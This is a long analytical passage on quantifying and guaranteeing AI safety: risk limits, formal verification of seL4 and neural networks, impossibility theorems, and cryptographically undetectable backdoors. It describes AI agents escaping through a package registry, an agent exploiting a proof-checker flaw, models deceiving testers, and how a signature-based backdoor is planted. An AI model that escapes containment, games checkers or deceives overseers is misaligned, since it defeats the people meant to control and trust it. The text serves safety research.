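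Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants developers to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent AI, meaning one that surpasses humans in every intellectual respect. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own estimate for advanced AI is 90 per cent. He hopes that a standard calculation shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures. The calculation would not determine the acceptable level of risk,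 δ, which would still have to be set separately.

Whoever sets δ also has to divide it among hazards and developers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI developers with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise have to add them up, and a government would have to add up the totals for all developers.

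Some developers have not yet set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 7 per cent on this criterion and advised the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody can estimate such numbers. AI has produced too few incidents to calculate rates from. Rare disasters and unforeseen causes are hard to estimate in any industry, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A firm limit would give companies a motive to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty would make easy to defend.

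They answer that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. A company would choose a limit, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. It would use that level to help choose a capability threshold, then rely mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk turned up was acceptable. Companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write down how much. Ziosi and colleagues add that when a threshold isn't tied to a concrete harm, developers find it harder to justify their safeguards or to judge how strong they should be.

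Koessler and colleagues suggest making estimates harder to skew by breaking a disaster into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the stages might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. If each of five stages has a one in a hundred chance of success, multiplying them gives one in ten billion. But this is valid only if each figure assumes success at the earlier stages. A group that can acquire a pathogen is probably better than most at the later stages, so the true risk could be far higher.

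Rough risk estimates can justify rejecting a system, but a guarantee that it meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year needs far better evidence. If assessors put the annual risk at 1 per cent and overestimated it by a factor of 10,000, the true risk would still be a hundred times the limit. If they put it at one in a billion and underestimated it by the same factor, the true risk would be a thousand times the limit. Guaranteeing a limit nearer one in a thousand would be less difficult where assessors can learn from smaller versions of the harm.

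### The argument from having no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safer by seeing it fail, finding out why and trying again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method will not work for AGI. At some level of capability, he writes, an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so developers must get its goals right on the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they have to apply those lessons to a system with far more options, and the new options may bring problems that the weaker systems never had.

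Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Developers could try to provoke the later problems in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee them all, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on the real system. Yudkowsky thinks people could do this with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

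He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is far looser than one in 100 million, but he thinks developers are not on course to meet it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that there will be a first critical try but thinks developers can learn a lot before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can build small models of alignment failures, study deception in advance and use AI to speed up safety research before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects developers to keep training their systems as capability grows gradually. He also argues that training rewards impressive work and so selects against systems that hide their abilities. But he concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve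 it in time.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Christiano, because it was a smaller failure that came first and that investigators could study. But its most direct lesson concerned a package registry. That lesson weakens Yudkowsky's argument only if the worst failures will resemble those developers have already seen, and one incident can't establish that.

Deception is a better test case, because both Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss it. Anthropic already warns that its models may recognise when they are being tested, so developers can study an early form of deception before a catastrophe, as Christiano expected. But this ability also makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, which worries Yudkowsky. Christiano replies that if developers solve deception, they can then study the other problems, and if they fail, the other problems hardly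 matter. That is true, but it assumes that developers can tell whether they have solved it.

The pace of progress also matters. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI could improve gradually until it can do research on its own and then jump to superintelligence. Developers would have little time to learn from the last survivable failure. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports a conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40 per cent chance of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is hearsay, and the same commenter still rates Christiano's forecasting record slightly above Yudkowsky's.

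Neither argument yields a value for δ. If evidence from weaker systems does not carry over, developers cannot bound the risk, but Yudkowsky needs his further claims about how hard alignment is to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain. If Christiano is right, developers will correct many faults before they become lethal, but those they miss may still be lethal. British aviation regulators could start from an observed accident rate because there had been enough accidents to calculate one. No such rate exists for extinction, so the case for a very small δ has to rest on proof, or on smaller failures and a reason to think they are representative.

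## How formal proof works on software and neural networks

A formal proof can rule out a failure that nobody has ever seen, which no accident record can do. Engineers have used proofs on working software and hardware for decades, and their experience shows fairly precisely when such a guarantee holds.

### From specification to checked proof

Take a program that is meant to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. It returns a if a > b, and otherwise it returns b. To verify it, an engineer first writes a specification. A natural attempt is that the result r must be at least as large as both numbers:

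r ≥ a and r ≥ b

The program meets this specification, but so does a program that returns |a| + |b|, which gives 8 for the numbers 3 and 5. The specification must also require that r equals a or b. A proof would not have revealed the omission, because the wrong program satisfies the incomplete specification.

The engineer also needs a formal model of the code, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. Suppose the program tests whether a − b > 0 instead of whether a > b, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. On a typical processor that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, the largest value is about 2.1 billion, and anything larger wraps round to a negative number. If a is 2 billion and b is minus 2 billion, the processor computes a − b as about minus 295 million, so the program wrongly returns b. A proof based on ordinary arithmetic would be valid despite this error.

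With the right specification and model, the proof is short. If a > b, the program returns a. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b. These two cases cover all of the about 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers. Proofs about larger programs depend on invariants, which are facts that stay true no matter how many times the program's operations run. No general procedure can determine whether any given program meets its specification, so people usually have to guide the proof.

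Finally, a proof checker goes through every step. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is routine work for a computer. In a well-designed proof assistant, only a small core of code can accept a theorem, so a mistake by the person writing the proof, or in the software that helps search for it, can make the proof fail but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Users still have to trust the core, which may have bugs, as the repairs to Lean showed.

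### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can do arbitrary damage. The developers kept seL4 very small. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counted 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C when it completed the first proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages.

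The theorem is that the C code always behaves as the specification requires. Klein (2009) described this as being able to predict how the kernel will behave in every possible situation. The team worked down from an abstract specification to a more detailed one that a computer can run, and then to the C code. At each stage it proved that the lower level allows only behaviour that the higher level also allows. It later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so that a bug in the compiler, which translates C into binary, could not invalidate the result unnoticed.

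This structure saves a good deal of work because, once the chain is in place, the team can prove many security properties about the short abstract specification and they hold for the code as well. Secrecy is harder because if a specification allows the kernel to do either of two things, code that chooses between them based on a secret can leak the secret while still meeting the specification. The team had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices.

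Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the labour involved.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5, of which 9 went on general tools |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the binary code matches the C code | 2 |

The correctness proof took more than nine times as much work as the kernel. With the tools already built, the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Even so, the kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a conventional security certificate with weaker requirements.

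The proof also uncovered mistakes that had not shown up in use. Student projects and early work on a version for other processors had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the team then found another 144 during verification. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. When the team checked the detailed specification earlier, it had found many equally simple mistakes that could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

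seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This contrast is the strongest practical evidence for formal proof, since the verified and unverified parts came from the same careful team.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

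According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the guarantee depends on seven assumptions about the code and the machine.

| Subject | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The routines that manage the processor's caches and address tables are correct |
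| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel to a proper starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers thought of every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to behave normally |
| Other devices | No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels (secrecy only) | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, so one program might infer another's secret from how long an operation takes. The proof of secrecy is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The developers also assume that their logic's axioms are consistent and that the checker was right to accept the proof. They consider both assumptions far safer than those in the table.

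On one circuit board, Klein and colleagues kept seeing interrupts (signals that demand the processor's attention) that were impossible according to their model. They could have amended the model to include the fault, but they would never have discovered it from the proof alone. On another occasion, they switched to a formally verified compiler and the verified kernel crashed, because a script that assembled the finished program relied on behavior of the old compiler that no standard guaranteed.

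A proof also has to be updated when the program changes. A small optimisation to the kernel that took a day to write typically took two or three days to verify. But one new feature, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verifying it took about a person-year. Retraining an AI model is a far larger change, because it can alter every number in the model.

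### Where verified systems fail

seL4 might be a flattering example, since few teams have spent so long on so little code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that other teams had verified. Each ran on several computers that had to keep their copies of the data consistent even when messages arrived late or a machine crashed. Programmers find such systems notoriously difficult to get right.

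The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

Many of the bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the world outside the proof. In Chapar, one of the three systems, the server code relied on every message arriving exactly once, but it used a network service that sometimes loses messages or delivers them twice. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In another system, Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request. The server answered both, so every later reply was matched to the wrong request. For example, a client that asked for the first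 item received the second.

The bugs in the tools were more worrying in one respect, because two of them could make the framework report that an incorrect program had passed verification. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make it act twice without violating anything its developers had proved.

These results support formal proof more than they might seem to. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols. Proof had apparently removed this class of error, the hardest one, from the verified systems. The remaining mistakes were in interfaces of a few hundred lines, where testers know to look, and testing tools that the researchers built could detect 13 of the 16. But the study covered only three prototypes and did not search the operating systems or hardware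 underneath, so the absence of reported bugs in those layers proves little.

### The VIPER dispute

In 1991, a dispute over what a developer may call "proved" reached the English courts. It concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that the British Ministry of Defence had designed for equipment in which a computer fault could kill people. Its designers described the chip at four levels, from a specification of each instruction down to a plan of the individual logic gates, and set out to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above.

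MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes how the designers of the VIPER chip claimed more than they had proved. At the end of 1986 they published a paper announcing that they had used formal methods to prove the gate-level design correct, although they made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished. The ministry licensed the technology to private firms, and magazines called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

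Meanwhile, Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge was trying to turn the designers' reasoning into a machine-checkable proof. Proving the link between the top two levels had taken three weeks by hand, but the mechanical version took six person-months and more than a million inference steps. Cohn then tried to connect the specification to the third level. By 1988 she had a partial proof of more than seven million steps and concluded that finishing it would take much more work. She also worried that buyers would misunderstand the word "correct", which meant only that a design matched its formal specification.

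Brock and Hunt's outside review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. The designers had checked the lower levels of the design largely by simulation, and halfway down the levels they had translated it informally from one language to another. The specification defined addition as an operation on strings of 32 bits without establishing that the result was the sum of two signed numbers. It also omitted several of the conditions under which the chip would halt, such as a memory failure, although halting was one of the chip's main safety features.

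In the report's foreword, John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted that the proof was incomplete. He was still confident in the chip because of careful argument, simulation and tests, and added that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct, since devices wear out. Others defended the original claim by pointing out that most published mathematics has never had a fully formal proof either, but VIPER's attraction was supposed to be that it offered more than ordinary careful checking.

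VIPER sold poorly, partly because it was slow and simple. Windley (1990) circulated a press report that an Australian railway-signalling firm, the first commercial user, was threatening legal action. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English company that had bought licences, sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Defending the ministry in Parliament, a minister conceded that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but said that it had been verified by the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991).

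Charter went bankrupt before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie confirms that nobody had found a bug in the chips, and VIPER may well have been an excellent processor, but the complaint was about the evidence. A customer who read that the chip was proved correct could not have known that only the link between the top two of its four levels had a complete machine-checked proof.

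### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

An engineer can write an exact model of such a network in a few lines. Proving properties of it is harder, because the engineer has little idea which invariants to look for. Nobody designs a network's weights one by one, and training does not produce an explanation of them. Even seL4's developers, who designed their kernel so that they could reason about it, spent most of their effort at one stage on invariants.

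Verification tools therefore often calculate bounds. They start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x). The output is the first minus the second, so it is always exactly 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, records only that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the largest possible second value from the smallest possible first value, and the reverse:

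[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]

The answer is sound, since the true output does lie between −1 and 1, but it is too loose to show that the output never exceeds 0.4. The method doesn't track the fact that both neurons have the same input, so it allows for one of them to be 0 while the other is 1.

Better tools keep track of how each value depends on the input. Here x is never negative, so both neurons simply return x, and x − x = 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the ReLU has a bend in the middle of the range, and the tool can enclose it between two straight lines:

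x ÷ 2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves ½ whatever x is, so the output must lie between −½ and ½. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still too wide to prove a limit of 0.4. The tool can then split the problem by the sign of x. When x is negative, both neurons return 0, and when it is positive, both return x. The output is 0 in either case, which completes the proof.

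Each such split may double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons of this type has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Tools avoid most of them by calculating bounds first and splitting only where necessary, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

Engineers face the same trade-off between soundness and usefulness in conventional software. Klein and colleagues calculated that seL4 might take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt, while the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. They thought most of the difference came from conservative assumptions in the calculation, but for safety they had to assume the higher figure. A fivefold difference is tolerable for many kernels. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer carry into the next and can quickly become too wide to rule anything out.

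### From aircraft advice to language models

One early success with networks of practical use involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, extended a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, and applied it to these networks.

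The researchers could write useful properties because the network's inputs and outputs had clear meanings. One property was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. Reluplex proved some properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on some. All the properties concerned the network's advice, but whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft move.

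Later tools can work on much larger networks. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, has included a version of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a typical proof in this field is local. It shows that small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph will not change its label, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

Language models are larger still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, calls even a model with a few billion weights "wildly larger" than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round their results, so the speaker argues that conclusions about real numbers would be irrelevant to the model. To show how much rounding can matter, MacKenzie cites a compound-interest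 problem to which four types of calculator gave four different answers, from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18.

### A property that means "not catastrophic"

Even if a tool could handle a network of any size, its user would still have to supply a property to prove. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a tool might prove that these probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. The talk mentions this as something that can be stated exactly, but this property has nothing to do with safety.

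The main difficulty is describing the relevant inputs mathematically, not their number, since a proof can cover infinitely many at once. "The other aircraft is more than a certain distance away" is a condition on one number. But nobody has a formula that picks out all requests from people who intend to build a weapon, which may look exactly like requests from students. Harmful outputs are just as hard to define, as the earlier example of a chatbot's advice showed.

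Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. In the talk, the speaker replies that biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and that such a proof would need perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It is much more realistic to prove that the machine will never make any sequence on a given list of known pathogens. A programmer can specify that property exactly, and the proof need not involve any biology. But it would give no protection against a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list.

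Developers can prove narrow properties of the software around an agent's model without examining the model's weights. They might verify that a filter blocks every network address outside an approved list, whatever the model tries to send. The isolation proofs for the seL4 kernel work this way. They don't assume that the programs running on the kernel are well behaved, so one of those programs could be a general agent.

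A verified kernel would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got out through the package registry, which they were meant to have access to. To close that route by proof, OpenAI would also have needed to verify the registry, or a barrier between it and the network. This is ordinary, though expensive, software verification, and it seems far more promising than trying to verify the agent itself. It can rule out some routes to a catastrophe, but the agent could still cause harm through routes it is allowed to use, such as a persuasive message to a person.

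### Proofs written by AI

Labour has always limited formal verification, and AI models can now do part of that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) by giving language models formal specifications and asking for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the percentages do not show the effect of the language alone. All the tasks were much smaller than an operating-system kernel. Stronger models have appeared since.

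In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts with Lean proofs. A reader can run Lean's checker on such a proof without trusting the model that wrote it or following the argument. The reader still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript, because the checker would also accept a proof of a subtly different statement.

This separation between writing and checking makes AI-written proofs attractive for safety. Suppose an AI model with hidden goals writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. If the specification is complete, the formal description of the machine is accurate and the checker is sound, the program does what the specification requires, regardless of the model's goals. The proof gives the user good evidence about this program but not about the model, which might still sabotage the next task if nobody asks for a proof.

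The remaining conditions are harder to meet when an AI does the work. If the model also writes the specification, it may write one that is easy to satisfy, such as the incomplete one that |a| + |b| passed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards finished proofs will favour easy specifications. Such training also favours exploiting errors in the proof checker. seL4's developers think an error in their checker is very unlikely to matter. That is reasonable when people write the proofs, since an honest author is unlikely to stumble on the exact flaw that would let a false claim pass. But an AI system can search for such flaws, and an OpenAI agent has already exploited one in Lean. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would help, and Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4, allows this.

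Some advocates want to go further and use AI to write verified software that replaces general agents altogether. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the software but doubts that it can replace them. Machine learning does some things better than any program people know how to specify, so companies will keep using it for those. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat the process in a loop. The proof that the tool's code is correct would still hold, but it would not cover what the robot did.

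## What the impossibility theorems rule out

A popular objection to safety guarantees is that mathematicians have already shown them to be impossible. Because some questions about programs are undecidable, the argument goes, nobody can prove an advanced AI safe, so AI safety is a lost cause. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* makes an academic version of the first half of this argument, using Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's halting problem to argue that any AI expressive enough for AGI will behave in undecidable ways. It infers that sufficiently powerful models will be unpredictable.

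A system can be unpredictable and still have proven limits. Hardly anyone can predict the next move of a strong chess program, yet a programmer can prove that the move will be legal. The isolation proofs for the seL4 kernel likewise hold no matter what the programs running on it do. The popular argument that unpredictability rules out safety guarantees is therefore incomplete without a theorem that excludes the particular guarantee in question.

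### No single test for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never prints the forbidden text F" is one example, and any sensible definition of safe behaviour would be another.

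The proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone had a procedure that always finishes and always answers correctly whether a program ever prints F. Given any program P and input x, that person could write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run P on x and discard anything it prints.
2. Print F.

Q prints F exactly when P halts on x, so the procedure would determine whether P halts on x. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the safety test cannot exist either.

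*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also gives a more direct argument. An adversary writes a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier declares the program aligned, the program produces a misaligned output. This defeats any verifier that must answer yes or no, but a sound verifier that may also answer "don't know" can give that answer here without being wrong.

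Proof has a related limit, of the kind Gödel discovered. For any fixed set of true axioms from which a computer can generate proofs, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms. If every program that never prints F had a proof of that fact, a computer could determine whether any given program is safe by searching through all the proofs while running the program on more and more inputs. It would eventually find either a proof or an F, but Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure.

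The impossibility theorems rule out a machine that a regulator could use to take any program from any developer and always determine correctly whether it is safe. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems together with Max Tegmark, replies that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design their own systems to be verifiable. A regulator could require each developer to supply a safety proof and refuse any program without one. Some safe programs would be refused, and their developers would lose a product, but nobody would be harmed.

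Omohundro's reply is correct and refutes the popular argument from Rice's theorem. It also puts a heavy burden on developers, who now train an AI model first and try to understand it afterwards. Melo and colleagues also conclude that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture from the start.

### Systems designed to halt

Undecidability of this kind depends on programs that may run forever. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the network's input is L bits long, a computer could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, so the question is decidable. Checking every input is infeasible in practice, because even a 300-bit input, about 38 letters of plain text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

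A guarantee that a program halts makes its other properties decidable only if its inputs are also bounded, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if halting alone were enough. For example, a program that takes any even number greater than 2 and checks whether it is the sum of two primes will always halt. But determining whether it ever answers "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not managed to do since 1742.

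Melo and colleagues propose a filter as a less demanding alternative to checking every input. The filter uses a judge function to examine each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock answer. The combined system meets the judge's standard on every input, and the proof does not involve the network's weights. Somebody still has to write a judge function that captures what people find acceptable, which Melo and colleagues concede is the main difficulty.

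The halting problem returns when a developer makes a language model into an agent by running it in a loop where it keeps choosing actions, because the loop may never end. A judge that approved each output separately has not judged the whole run. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a computer with one megabit of memory. That limit is still high, since a supercomputer checking a billion billion cases a second would need two weeks to check 2⁸⁰ cases.

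They also suggest giving the agent a utility function in which the cost of time eventually outweighs any reward:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t. The cost is a much weaker safeguard than a counter in the surrounding software, because it works only if the agent pursues U, while the counter stops the agent regardless of its goals. Melo and colleagues set out to address this very problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers wrote down. Halting also does not undo what an agent has already started. If the agent has copied a program to another computer, that program will keep running after the counter reaches its limit.

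### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Rice's theorem does not apply to an audit of one finite network, but cryptography creates a different obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell applicants guaranteed approval by telling them which few digits of the requested amount to change.

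A dishonest trainer can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get their normal answers. With the secret key, the trainer can adjust any input so that it passes, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An auditor who reads the code might notice the checker but could not trigger the backdoor.

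This method works on any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the altered numbers from properly generated ones unless it can also solve certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor is activated by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who compares one altered input with its original can find the key and use it.

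The result limits what auditors can formally certify. A fast, sound method for certifying that small changes to an input never reverse a network's decision could not certify any backdoored network. Since no fast method can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, it would also fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained ones.

These results depend on a malicious trainer, an auditor with limited computing power, and unproven hardness assumptions. They do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues think that existing methods would probably detect a backdoor planted only by poisoning the training data. They call their construction for random weights a proof of concept, because developers usually train all the layers afterward, and they leave open whether the backdoor could survive that. The signature backdoor can survive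 further training, because they prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with only a small increase in size, so that the standard training method no longer changes it.

A client can get round the theorem by checking the training as well as the finished model. The client supplies the random numbers, or several independent servers generate them together, and the trainer proves that it ran the agreed algorithm. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training. They also require the client to know which algorithm it wants, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the trainer supplies the expertise. An auditor of a leading AI developer faces this harder case.

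Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the answers, which cancels small alterations. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger alterations, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. Goldwasser has since worked with others on removing backdoors without first detecting them. Later results extend the cryptographic approach to filters and show that, under certain conditions, no filter much weaker than a model can reliably pick out harmful prompts.

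An auditor who distrusts a developer cannot confirm that a model is safe by examining its weights alone. A developer could face the same problem with its own model if it let an AI with hidden goals run the training.

### Writing down "harm"

Filters, certificates and proofs all need a definition of what they are meant to prevent. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. Young treats the truth about what is harmful as a random variable O, and the specification as another, I. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the specification. Young's theorem is

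I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

The argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. This shows only that I(O; I) is no greater than H(O). To exclude equality, Young assumes that harm is "external" to the specification, so the specification never settles every case. But mutual information is H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once I is known, so the conclusion is very close to the assumption. The assumption is plausible because doctors have tried for millennia to avoid harm and still cannot fully specify it, as Young notes elsewhere, but the mathematics adds little to that observation.

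An incomplete specification can still prevent all the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose an agent has 100 equally likely actions, of which 50 are harmful. A lenient rule classifies 90 correctly, but permits five harmful actions and forbids five harmless ones. A strict rule forbids all 50 harmful actions and 25 harmless ones. Young proposes I(O; I) ÷ H(O) as a measure of alignment quality. The lenient rule scores 0.53 and the strict rule only 0.31, even though only the strict rule prevents every harmful action. For a general agent, it is hard to find a strict rule that still permits useful work, and to know that the rule has no gaps.

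Dalrymple and colleagues offer, as a starting point for a specification, a definition of harm based on a causal model, which represents how events affect one another. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a doctor gives a drug after which the patient lives three years, when another drug would have given five. The doctor has harmed the patient if the default is four years, but not if it is two years because that is how long untreated patients live. A verifier can apply this definition exactly, but people have to choose the default and the values of the outcomes, and they may disagree about both.

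An AI would also have to interpret its instructions correctly. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, calls checking this "semantic self-verification" and reports a proof that even a simplified version is NP-complete. Computers can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Young's proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of constraints. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two meanings, and each constraint limits which meanings fit together. With 100 such terms, the number of possible combinations of meanings is about 10³⁰.

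Young concludes that any AI that makes these judgements quickly must rely on heuristics and leave some cases unverified. That follows only for the worst cases, and only if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Software routinely solves large practical problems of this type. Verifying the aircraft networks that Reluplex handled is also NP-complete, yet Reluplex proved useful properties of them. An AI that found a consistent interpretation could also submit it for a quick check, although that interpretation may not be the intended one.

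Young proposes getting around both results by limiting what a machine can physically do. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does, and engineers could limit a robot's speed, force and reach in the same way. This is sensible for robots but much less useful for an agent that acts through text and code, where the nearest equivalent is to cut its connections.

### Trusting a successor

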